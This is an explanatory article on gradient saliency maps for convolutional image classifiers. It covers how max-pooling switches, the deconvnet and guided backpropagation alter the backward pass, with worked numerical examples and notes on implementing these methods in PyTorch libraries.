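# Guided backpropagation and the effect of max-pooling on gradient saliency maps

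## What does a gradient saliency map show?

Guided backpropagation, introduced by Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues in 2014, is a technique for visualizing what a convolutional neural network responds to in an image. It is one of several methods that produce a saliency map, an array the same size as the image that gives each pixel a score for its influence on a chosen output of the network. Many of these methods start from the derivative of that output with respect to the pixels, which guided backpropagation deliberately alters. The unaltered derivative is called the true gradient, or vanilla gradient, and is the standard for judging the altered one.

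### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values and returns one number, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) treats a logit as the amount of evidence for its class, and a probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence.

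A stack of layers lies between the pixels and the logits. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) explains that the layer uses the same weights at every position. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine for each of the red, green and blue channels. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between sums, so a stride of two roughly halves the height and width of the feature map.

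A ReLU, the function max(x, 0), usually follows a convolution. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Max-pooling then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window, so a 2×2 window holding 1, 7, 3 and 2 becomes a single 7. The last layers are typically fully connected, so each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. Each number the network computes along the way is the activation of a unit, or neuron.

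### From a class score back to the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. They began with a case where the answer is easy. If the score were a linear function of the image, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight in w would give the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

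S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

The saliency map is this w, computed separately for each image and class. Here S is the logit of the chosen class. They had trained their network, which had five convolution layers followed by fully connected ones, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The map needed no extra training and no annotation beyond the class labels.

Backpropagation supplies the derivative. It is the chain rule, run from one output back to the pixels. Suppose the first layer computes a₁ from the image, the second computes a₂ from a₁, and the last computes S from a₂. Then

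∂S/∂x = ∂S/∂a₂ · ∂a₂/∂a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x,

and backpropagation multiplies these factors from left to right. Each layer receives a signal from the layer above, the top gradient, multiplies it by its own local derivative and hands the result down. For a convolution this means convolving the top gradient with a flipped copy of the filter. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input was positive and 0 elsewhere, so the backward pass multiplies the top gradient by a record of which inputs were positive, the forward mask. A max-pooling layer sends the gradient to the position that held the maximum, and therefore needs a stored note of that position, the switch. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. For a saliency map the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels, at the cost of a single backward pass.

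A network with two pixels, one ReLU and one output is small enough to do by hand:

z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, h = max(z, 0), S = 3h.

For the image x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives z = 0.5, h = 0.5 and S = 1.5. In the backward pass, the output weight makes the top gradient at the ReLU equal to 3. Since z was positive, the forward mask is 1 and the 3 passes through. The first-layer weights then give 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂. As a check, raising x₁ by 0.01 increases the score to 1.56, a change of 6 × 0.01, while raising x₂ by 0.01 instead lowers it to 1.47, a change of −3 × 0.01. The saliency map is (6, −3), or (6, 3) if only the magnitudes are kept.

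A darker image, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, gives z = −0.5. The mask is then 0, so both entries of the map are zero, even though the network and its weights are the same.

The choice of the logit over the probability also matters. Write P for the probability of the chosen class and Pₖ, Sₖ for the probability and logit of class k. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂P/∂xᵢ = P · (∂S/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ),

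so the gradient of a probability mixes in the gradients of all the other classes, and it shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Simonyan and colleagues gave a related reason for using logits when they searched for images that maximise a class: one can raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of the competitors.

### Sensitivity is not contribution

A pixel's value in the map measures how much the chosen neuron's response would change if that pixel changed slightly in this image (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016, *Salient deconvolutional networks*). Equivalently, large values mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The map does not show which parts of the image the score came from.

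The two-pixel network shows the difference. In the first image, x₁ has a derivative of 6, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by only 1.5 because the ReLU's output reaches zero before x₁ does. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel value and adding the results gives 6 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, three times the actual score. Unlike the plain gradient, some attribution methods divide the score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this property as completeness.

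A gradient saliency map can also miss a pixel that contributes to the score. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a case of saturation, which one can write as S = 1 − max(1 − x₁ − x₂, 0), where S is the score and x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values. The score is 0 when both pixels are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so the two pixels together account for the whole score. But the function is flat at (1, 1), so the gradient is zero for both pixels.

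A gradient saliency map can also highlight pixels that are not evidence for the class. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the rooster score, so the map would mark the flowers even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. This example is hypothetical, but they also ran a test on 5,040 ImageNet images. They replaced 9×9 patches with random values, starting with the patches that a map scored highest, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. The score fell more slowly when patches were ordered by the gradient than when they were ordered by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the score itself backwards through the network. Ordinary photographs don't contain patches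 of random noise, so part of any such fall may be a reaction to the noise. Still, the result is what one would expect if sensitivity and contribution differ in real networks as well as toy ones.

Gradient saliency maps do carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects, taking the most salient pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient as a sample of the background, then finding the object's outline with a colour-segmentation algorithm. This gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, was trained with location labels. It is less clear how much of the outline the maps carry, since Simonyan and colleagues added the segmentation step because a map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object.

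In a small experiment, Birchfield trained a network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a 5×5 white square to the corner of every automobile picture. On test images with the square, the peak of the gradient map fell inside it 96% of the time. For a network trained without the square, it never did. The map therefore exposed the first network's use of the square as a shortcut. On test images without the square, that network's map still peaked in the same corner 56% of the time. This is less odd for a map of sensitivity than for a map of what the network found in the picture, because a change in that corner could still move the score.

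### Two uses of the same map

The backward pass can start at any unit in any layer, not only at a class output. Researchers have used the resulting pictures for two purposes that are easy to confuse.

Saliency maps are used for two purposes. The first is to find out what a hidden unit responds to. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a backward pass, the deconvnet, to reveal the input patterns that excite individual feature maps at any layer. In this kind of work, researchers first search a large collection for images that strongly excite the unit, then run the backward pass to find the part of each image responsible. The second purpose is to explain a decision, such as which pixels in a photograph the label "rooster" depended on. Simonyan and colleagues' class maps serve this purpose.

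Olah and colleagues distinguish feature visualisation, which generates examples of what a unit or a network responds to, from attribution, which studies what part of a given example made the network respond as it did. The terms can be confusing because, as they note, attribution has also been called "feature visualization". Under their distinction, even the deconvnet's pictures of hidden units are attributions, since they start from an existing image. Feature visualisation in the stricter sense creates a new image, for instance by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit fires strongly.

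The two uses set different standards for a map. For a hidden unit, a crisp picture of an eye or a wheel may be enough, provided the picture depends on the unit and not only on the photograph. A crisp picture of the whole animal is not enough to explain a class decision, because the map should also change when one asks about a different class in the same photograph, and the pixels it marks should affect the score. Guided backpropagation was developed for the first use. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes it as intended to show more clearly the features that triggered high-level units. People later applied it to class decisions.

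### How the drawing changes the picture

For a colour image, a gradient is an array of signed numbers, three per pixel, and turning it into a viewable image requires several decisions. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that people see the visualisation and not the underlying scores, and found that naive visualisations may not reflect the scores faithfully.

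Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, so their maps show how strongly a pixel matters but not in which direction. Whether discarding the sign loses useful information depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues note that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient there indicates support for the class. On ImageNet they got clearer pictures from absolute values, possibly because the sign depends on the object's surroundings. A ball, for example, gives negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients if it is white on a dark one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) shows its maps both as absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative values.

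Next, the gradients for the three colour channels have to be combined into one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude among the three. Other software takes the sum or a norm, according to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019). For a pixel with gradients 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, the maximum magnitude is 0.5, the Euclidean norm is about 0.71 and the sum is 0.1. The pixel can therefore look bright if the software takes the norm and nearly black if it takes the sum.

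A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, so if the largest sets the top of the brightness scale, almost everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile for this reason. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead apply an S-shaped curve whose scale depends on an extreme quantile of the map. Both methods make faint responses easier to see, but the viewer can no longer tell how much larger the strongest gradients were than the others.

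Some methods also multiply the map by the image before display. This makes the picture look sharper, but a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none, and a black pixel, stored as 0, is always 0 in the map. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but whose map does not show the ball. Averaging several maps is also a display choice of sorts. Simonyan and colleagues computed ten maps on cropped and mirrored versions of each image and published the average.

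With the usual conventions, the true gradient of an ordinary trained network tends to look speckled. Bright dots gather loosely around the object, but many lie elsewhere, and neighbouring pixels often have very different values. Samek and colleagues found large values in the empty sky behind a volcano. Smilkov and colleagues called the match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". They left open whether the scattered dots accurately reflect how the network works or whether the raw gradient is a poor measure of importance. Max-pooling is one suspected source of the speckle. Guided backpropagation produces far less speckle for the same network and photograph.

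## What does max-pooling throw away, and how do stored switches recover it?

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window and discards that value's position and all the smaller values. A stored switch records the position but not the smaller values, so unpooling with switches only approximately inverts pooling.

Pooling discards position deliberately, because a classifier should give a cat the same label after the cat moves two pixels to the left. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) motivate pooling by explaining that pooled values depend less on a pattern's exact location, so later layers can extract features that tolerate small shifts.

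The losses multiply from layer to layer. VGG-16, a widely used classifier with 13 convolution layers and three fully connected ones, has five max-pooling layers, each with a 2×2 window and a stride of two. After the first pooling layer, a value could have come from any of four positions. After the second it could have come from any of 16, and after the fifth from any of 4⁵ = 1,024, a square of 32 × 32. A photograph 224 pixels wide ends up as a map seven cells wide. These counts include only the effect of pooling, and the convolutions in between further widen the region that each cell depends on.

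### A worked example

Here is a 4×4 feature map with its four 2×2 windows marked, and the pooled map on the right:

```
1  0 | 2  1
0  3 | 0  0          3  2
-----+-----    →     4  5
4  1 | 0  2
0  0 | 5  1
```

The 2, the 3 and the 4 lie on a diagonal, as the responses to a slanting edge might, but the pooled map doesn't show this. Each maximum could have come from any of the four cells in its window, so 4⁴ = 256 arrangements of the maxima would give the same pooled map. The switches record the actual arrangement: the 3 at row 2, column 2; the 2 at row 1, column 3; the 4 at row 3, column 1; and the 5 at row 4, column 3.

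Suppose the top gradient in the backward pass has rows (1 2) and (−1 3). Each of these four numbers must be passed back to a window of four cells. The table shows the result of using the switches to place each number, always placing it in the top-left cell, and dividing it equally among the four cells.

| Row | With switches | Always top-left | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 |
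| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 3, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75 |

Switches put the four entries in the right cells and leave the other twelve at zero. This restores the diagonal, now with the values 2, 1 and −1. The top-left rule also gives four entries and twelve zeros, but it puts the 1 and the 3 in the wrong cells and breaks the diagonal. Spreading each entry evenly over its window leaves no zeros. Each window still has the right total, but its cells don't show where the maximum was.

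In a single layer, these errors are at most one cell in each direction. Over five layers, ignoring the convolutions, the top-left rule can put a value 31 cells too far up and 31 too far left. Spreading the value evenly leaves 1/1,024 of it in each of 1,024 cells.

### The true gradient already uses the switches

Write x for the feature map, y for the pooled map and Ω(p) for the window that produces the pooled cell p. The forward pass is

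y(p) = max x(q) over all q in Ω(p),

and the switch s(p) is the q at which the maximum occurs. For an output S, the backward pass is

∂S/∂x(q) = Σ ∂S/∂y(p), summed over all p with s(p) = q.

If no window has its maximum at q, the sum is empty and the derivative is zero. When windows don't overlap, as in the example, the sum has at most one term. Simonyan and colleagues write out this case, and Mahendran and Vedaldi give the general form. The general form matters for the overlapping 3×3 windows with a stride of two that were common at the time, because one cell can be the maximum of up to four windows and then receives the sum of their signals.

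We can check the formula on the example. Raising the 3 in the first window by 0.1 raises the pooled value to 3.1 and S by 0.1 × 1. Raising the 1 in the same window by 0.1 changes nothing, since it would have to grow by more than 2 to become the maximum. The derivative is therefore 1 at the cell containing 3 and 0 at the cell containing 1. The "with switches" column of the table is the true gradient with respect to the feature map. Even spreading would give the true gradient if the layer took averages instead of maxima.

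Once the switches are fixed, max-pooling copies certain cells of its input, so it can be written as y = Px, where P is a matrix of zeros and ones. Unpooling with switches and backpropagation both multiply by the transpose of P, so a visualization method that uses the switches handles this step exactly as the true gradient does.

### Three meanings of "blur"

People describe saliency maps as blurred or fuzzy for three different reasons, and only two of them have to do with lost positions:

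- **Displacement.** Values land in the wrong cells, as under the top-left rule. Edges break up or jitter.
- **Spreading.** Each value is shared among several cells, as in the last column of the table. Edges widen into blocks.
- **Speckle.** Every value is in the cell where the derivative belongs, but neighbouring values differ so much that the picture has no clear outlines.

The true gradient of a max-pooling layer is sparse, and it neither shifts nor spreads the signal. The defect that Mahendran and Vedaldi call "fuzzy" in a classifier's gradient map is closer to speckle than to blur.

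In the backward pass, the convolution below a pooling layer makes the sparse map denser by replacing each non-zero entry with a scaled copy of the corresponding filter. A 3×3 filter turns one entry into a 3×3 patch. The patch has the filter's pattern, such as a short edge, and the switches determine where it goes. If the switches place neighbouring patches along a contour, the short edges can join into a longer one.

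### Where the switches came from

Switches entered this line of work through a model for reconstructing images, not for explaining classifiers. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues argued in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010) that pooling edge information over space destroys cues such as edge intersections, parallelism and symmetry. Their model learned image features without labels and had no pooling layers, but its higher layers did not learn to represent object parts or whole objects.

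Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max-pooling and stored the switches for each image. Each of the model's four layers learned to reconstruct the image itself, not just the output of the layer below, by alternately unpooling and filtering down to the pixels. The switches made this possible by giving even the top layer a direct path to the image. Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credits earlier work that had already stored the positions of the maxima in single-layer autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input.

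In a 2011 test very similar to the worked example, Zeiler and colleagues reconstructed images from the 25 strongest activations in a layer and changed only the unpooling method. The original switches gave sharp reconstructions, spreading each value evenly over its window blurred them, and placing each value at the centre of its window caused jitter. Object recognition based on the reconstructions was also less accurate without the original switches. The result doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary classifier, because this model also pooled across neighbouring feature maps. Its switches recorded which map a value came from, and losing that information caused the most severe distortions. In the classifiers that Mahendran and Vedaldi examined, switches made the pictures only slightly clearer than unpooling to the centre.

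Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, also use switches, under the name "pooling indices". *SegNet* (Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla, 2015) introduced a network that shrinks the image with max-pooling, then enlarges the result by unpooling with the stored positions and fills in the zeros with trained filters. A switch for a 2×2 window takes two bits, while the window's four numbers take 128 bits at the usual 32-bit precision. Using a fixed set of positions, or copying each value into every cell, worked "quite poorly" in the paper's tests. Networks that kept the full feature maps did best, which is consistent with switches not recovering the smaller values. *U-NetMN and SegNetMN* (2025) describes a more recent SegNet-style network for radar images that relies on stored positions to restore boundaries.

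### The deconvnet, step by step

For the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus took the reconstruction half of the 2011 model and attached it to a classifier that they had already trained. It has no weights of its own. As *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* explains, one first runs the classifier on an image and stores the switches, then chooses one activation in some layer and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The following steps carry the signal down:

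1. **Unpool.** Put each value at the position given by its switch and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
2. **Rectify.** Set negative values to zero. The classifier's own feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed maps to share this property. This is the backward ReLU.
3. **Filter.** Convolve the result with the classifier's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

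These steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels, with unpooling only for layers that have pooling. The name comes from the last of these steps, convolution with the flipped filters, which people often call "deconvolution" although it does not undo the original convolution.

In the worked example, unpooling the signal (1 2), (−1 3) gives the "with switches" column of the table. Rectifying changes the −1 to 0. Filtering then sums three copies of the flipped filter, scaled by 2, 1 and 3 and centred on the three remaining nonzero positions. The true gradient would keep the −1, because the feature map is positive (4) at that position and the forward mask lets the signal through.

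The two methods differ mainly in how they handle the ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues compared them layer by layer and found that the deconvnet's unpooling and filtering steps match the true gradient's. So if a deconvnet picture looks sharper than the true gradient for the same network, the switches can't be the reason.

### What the pictures were good for

For each feature map in a sample, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images and showed each reconstruction next to the image patch it came from. Second-layer maps responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer maps to more specific parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in various poses. The reconstructions were sometimes more informative than the patches. For one fifth-layer map,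 the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass behind the objects.

They also drew pictures at intervals during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, but the upper layers took 40 to 50, which suggested that stopping early would leave them unfinished.

The best-known use was to improve a network's design. Zeiler and Fergus examined the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to win the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Its first layer had 11×11 filters with a stride of four. Many of these filters picked up either very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between, and the pictures of the second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to two. The new network kept more information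 in its first two layers, and the pictures of its second layer no longer showed aliasing.

Accuracy also improved. The share of validation images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% for their copy of the original network to 16.5% for the new one. The first layer's contribution is hard to isolate because the new network also had a stride of two in its second layer and denser connections in the third to fifth. The deconvnet revealed the aliasing in the second layer, but diagnosing the first layer didn't require it, since one can look at those filters directly.

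Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by sliding a grey square across three test images. When the square covered the region shown in a feature map's picture, that map's activity dropped sharply. This supports reading the picture as the part of the image that excited the feature map, though three images is a small sample. The test also showed that such a picture need not explain the classifier's decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to some lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

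### Each picture depends on one photograph

The switches come from the forward pass on a particular image, so a deconvnet picture depends on both the chosen unit and that image's switches. A viewer can't tell from a single picture which of them produced a given line. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, conclude that the deconvnet does not directly show learned features. Zeiler and Fergus likewise note that the switches are specific to the input image, so a reconstruction resembles a small piece of it.

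Zeiler and colleagues had already shown with their 2011 model how much the switches can change a reconstruction. They started from the same fourth-layer feature map for several photographs, including faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner. The filters were the same each time, but the reconstructions were quite different.

The work on stochastic pooling provides a more direct test. Stochastic pooling chooses a cell in each window at random, with larger values more likely to be chosen, and the deconvnet uses the chosen positions as switches. Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed a picture of a horse from the third layer of such a network. The horse remained recognisable, with small local distortions that varied from one draw to the next. When they gave every cell in a window the same chance, almost all of the structure disappeared, especially if they did this in the lower layers. The comparison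 covers one image, but it shows that much of the reconstructed horse came from the positions.

The first pooling layer of VGG-16 has 64 feature maps, each with 112 × 112 windows, so its switches take up about 1.6 million bits, compared with about 1.2 million for the 224 × 224 colour photograph. These figures measure storage, not information, and many of the switches are redundant because neighbouring feature maps respond to the same edges. Even so, the set of switches is large enough to hold a detailed trace of the photograph.

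Switches may make the deconvnet's pictures recognisable even when the network is untrained. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports that the deconvnet produced only noise for a random three-layer network, but a recognisable picture of a tabby cat once a max-pooling layer was added. The dependence on switches also limits where the deconvnet is useful. Springenberg and colleagues had built a classifier with no pooling layers, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures for its higher layers, so they developed guided backpropagation to visualize that network.

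## How does guided backpropagation work, and on which networks?

Guided backpropagation changes how ordinary backpropagation handles ReLUs. At each ReLU, it passes a value back only if that value and the ReLU's input in the forward pass are both positive. It treats all other layers, including convolutions and pooling, as ordinary backpropagation does.

### A network without switches

Guided backpropagation was a by-product of research by Springenberg and colleagues into which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. They suspected that max-pooling helps mainly by shrinking the feature maps, which lets later layers cover more of the image. A convolution with a stride of two also shrinks the maps, so they replaced each pooling layer with one and trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

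Its error was 9.08%, against 9.74% for the original network with pooling. The extra convolutions explain part of the gain, because adding them while keeping the pooling gave 9.31%. Deleting the pooling layers and increasing the stride of the existing convolutions raised the error to 10.19%. On ImageNet, a larger network without pooling ranked a wrong class first for 41.2% of the validation images, against 40.7% for the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which had about six times as many parameters. In 2014, these results were good enough to justify dropping pooling.

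A network without pooling has no switches, so a deconvnet can be run on it without an input image. This produced a pattern for each filter in the first three layers, but it did not work for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues argue that a unit in a high layer responds to many variants of a pattern, so no single image can represent them all. A reasonable reconstruction therefore has to use information from a specific photograph, and without switches, that information must come from another source.

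### Three rules for the ReLU

Write x for the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, g for the top gradient and r for the signal that the ReLU hands down. The forward mask, 1[x > 0], is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The three methods then use these rules:

- **True gradient:** r = 1[x > 0] · g
- **Deconvnet:** r = max(g, 0)
- **Guided backpropagation:** r = 1[x > 0] · max(g, 0)

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives equivalent formulas and notes that other researchers later reinvented the guided rule under the name DeSaliNet. The table applies the rules to four units.

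| Unit | Input x | Top gradient g | True gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B was inactive, so a small change to its input could not have affected the output, yet the deconvnet passes back its value of 4. Unit C was active and lowered the output, and only the true gradient keeps this information. Guided backpropagation keeps only unit A's value. Springenberg and colleagues chose the name because the sign of the top gradient adds a guidance signal from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. The thresholded method RectGrad, from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), includes the guided rule as a special case.

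### The whole backward pass

To compute a map for one photograph:

1. Run the network on the photograph. Store the forward mask of every ReLU and the switches of any max-pooling layers.
2. Choose a hidden unit or a logit. Set the signal to 1 there and to 0 at all the other units in its layer.
3. Move down one layer at a time, applying the guided rule at every ReLU and treating all other layers as the true gradient does.
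4. Stop at the pixels and display the result.

Starting from the unit's own activation, as the deconvnet does, multiplies the whole map by that number and leaves the pattern unchanged.

The finished map can contain negative values because no ReLU lies between the first convolution and the pixels. In the two-pixel network from the first section, z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and S = 3 · max(z, 0), so the gradient reaching the ReLU from above is 3. For the image (1, 0.5), z is 0.5. Both z and the incoming gradient are positive, so guided backpropagation gives (6, −3), which equals the true gradient.

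If the output weight were −3 instead, the true gradient would be (−6, 3), but guided backpropagation would give (0, 0). Reversing the sign of a score therefore doesn't reverse its guided map. For the same reason, subtracting one logit's guided map from another's generally doesn't give the guided map for the difference between the logits, although this works for true gradients.

A hidden unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, and the guided rule applies to its top gradient, which is the sum of the gradients they send back. If those gradients are 3 and −2, the rule passes 1. If they are 3 and −4, it passes nothing, even though one of them is positive.

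### The case for dropping negative signals

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what excites a chosen unit, and a neuron with a negative top gradient lowers that unit's activation. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, extend this reasoning to class decisions. A pixel can raise a class score by activating a feature that supports the class or by suppressing a feature that counts against it. In the second case, the pixel's influence is evidence that something is absent. Joshi and Guerzhoy argue that showing this kind of evidence makes less sense because a photograph lacks far more features than it contains.

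With the guided rule, they write, a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path along which every hidden unit is active and every partial derivative is positive. Such a path does not guarantee that the pixel stands out, because negative signals can outweigh the path's contribution in a sum. For pixels with negative values in the map, the partial derivative at the last step of the path is negative.

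Joshi and Guerzhoy used guided backpropagation on a version of VGG-16 that they had retrained to recognise which of four orientations a photograph is in. In a correctly classified indoor photograph, the map highlighted the outline of a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph that the network classified as upright, it highlighted a wine glass, which suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture. They describe such interpretations as "necessarily speculative", and they did not test this one, for example by removing the glass and checking whether the classification changed.

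### Why the result is not a gradient

Consider a network with one input and two identical ReLUs, whose output is the difference between them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0, so the derivative is 0 too. For a positive x, backpropagation sends 1 to one ReLU and −1 to the other, and the two signals cancel at the input. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and returns 1. If both output weights were 100 times larger, f would still be zero everywhere, but guided backpropagation would return 100. The deconvnet gives the same wrong result, for negative x as well as positive.

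A network that always outputs 0 computes the same function and gets a map of 0. Guided backpropagation therefore lacks implementation invariance, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines as the property that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. True gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same derivative however the function is divided into steps. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still includes implementation invariance among the axioms.

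The zero network is an artificial example, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that different sets of weights can often compute the same function. Training could reach either of two such sets, depending on the random starting point, and an explanation of a decision shouldn't depend on which one it reached. This objection is weaker for pictures of hidden units, because someone who inspects a hidden unit is already asking about the implementation.

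Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example in which guided backpropagation misses an input that clearly matters:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1. Raising x₂ to 2 lowers it to 0, and the true gradient is (1, −1). But the signal that reaches the ReLU around x₂ is negative, so guided backpropagation sets it to zero and the guided map is (1, 0). If the inputs are never negative, removing that ReLU leaves the function unchanged but makes x₂ appear in the guided map, which becomes (1, −1).

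For a classifier, this means that evidence against a class can drop out of the map. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, identify this as a weakness that guided backpropagation shares with the deconvnet. Some evidence in favour of a class disappears too, as the earlier saturation example shows:

S = 1 − max(1 − x₁ − x₂, 0).

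At (0.2, 0.2) the function isn't yet saturated. Raising either pixel lowers the hidden unit, which has a weight of −1 in the score, so the score rises and the true gradient is (1, 1). The guided rule blocks that −1, so the map is (0, 0). Joshi and Guerzhoy want to leave out this indirect evidence, which is the only evidence in this example.

### The original comparison

Springenberg and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with the true gradient and the deconvnet on their ImageNet network. To provide switches for the deconvnet, they replaced the strides with 2×2 max-pooling after training. In the highest layers, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

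The comparison may have been unfair to the deconvnet, because the network had never trained with the pooling layers they added. As a control, they visualized units in the last fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a standard network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

They judged all these pictures by eye, from a small number of photographs, with no numerical measure of quality. The comparison supports their claim that guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures and does not need switches. It doesn't test whether the highlighted pixels affect the unit more than other pixels do.

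"Striving for Simplicity" explains that guided backpropagation doesn't need switches because the pattern of active ReLUs in a sense takes their place. A switch marks one cell per pooling window, whereas the mask from the forward pass records whether the filter responded at every cell of every feature map. When a strided convolution spreads a signal over several cells during the backward pass, the mask of the ReLU below removes the signal from cells where that ReLU was inactive.

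The mask holds a lot of positional information. In the first layer of the ImageNet network alone, it has about 290,000 yes-or-no entries, from 96 feature maps of roughly 55 × 55 cells. Like the switches, these entries come from one photograph, so guided backpropagation doesn't produce the image-independent pictures that the network without pooling had seemed to offer. But the true gradient uses the same mask, so the mask alone can't explain why guided pictures look sharper.

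### How software implements it

Deep-learning libraries already compute true gradients, so an implementation only has to override the backward step of the ReLU. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, does this with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs when the backward pass reaches a given module. The hook at each ReLU receives the gradients at the ReLU's output and input, which are (1, 4, −2, −3) and (1, 0, −2, 0) in the four-unit example. Setting the negative values of the input gradient to zero gives the guided result, (1, 0, 0, 0). Doing the same to the output gradient gives the deconvnet's result, (1, 4, 0, 0). A single option in the code switches between the two methods.

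TorchRay, another PyTorch library, instead defines a new ReLU with the usual forward step and a custom backward step that sets the signal to zero wherever the stored input or the signal itself is negative.

Errors in using such code are easy to overlook because the result still looks like a saliency map. The most common ones concern how the model's author wrote the network:

- **ReLUs called as functions.** PyTorch offers the ReLU both as a module, `torch.nn.ReLU`, and as a plain function. Captum attaches its hooks only to the modules. Captum's *FAQ* therefore lists guided backpropagation among the methods that don't work properly with functional activations. If every ReLU in the network is a function call, the output is simply the true gradient under the wrong name.
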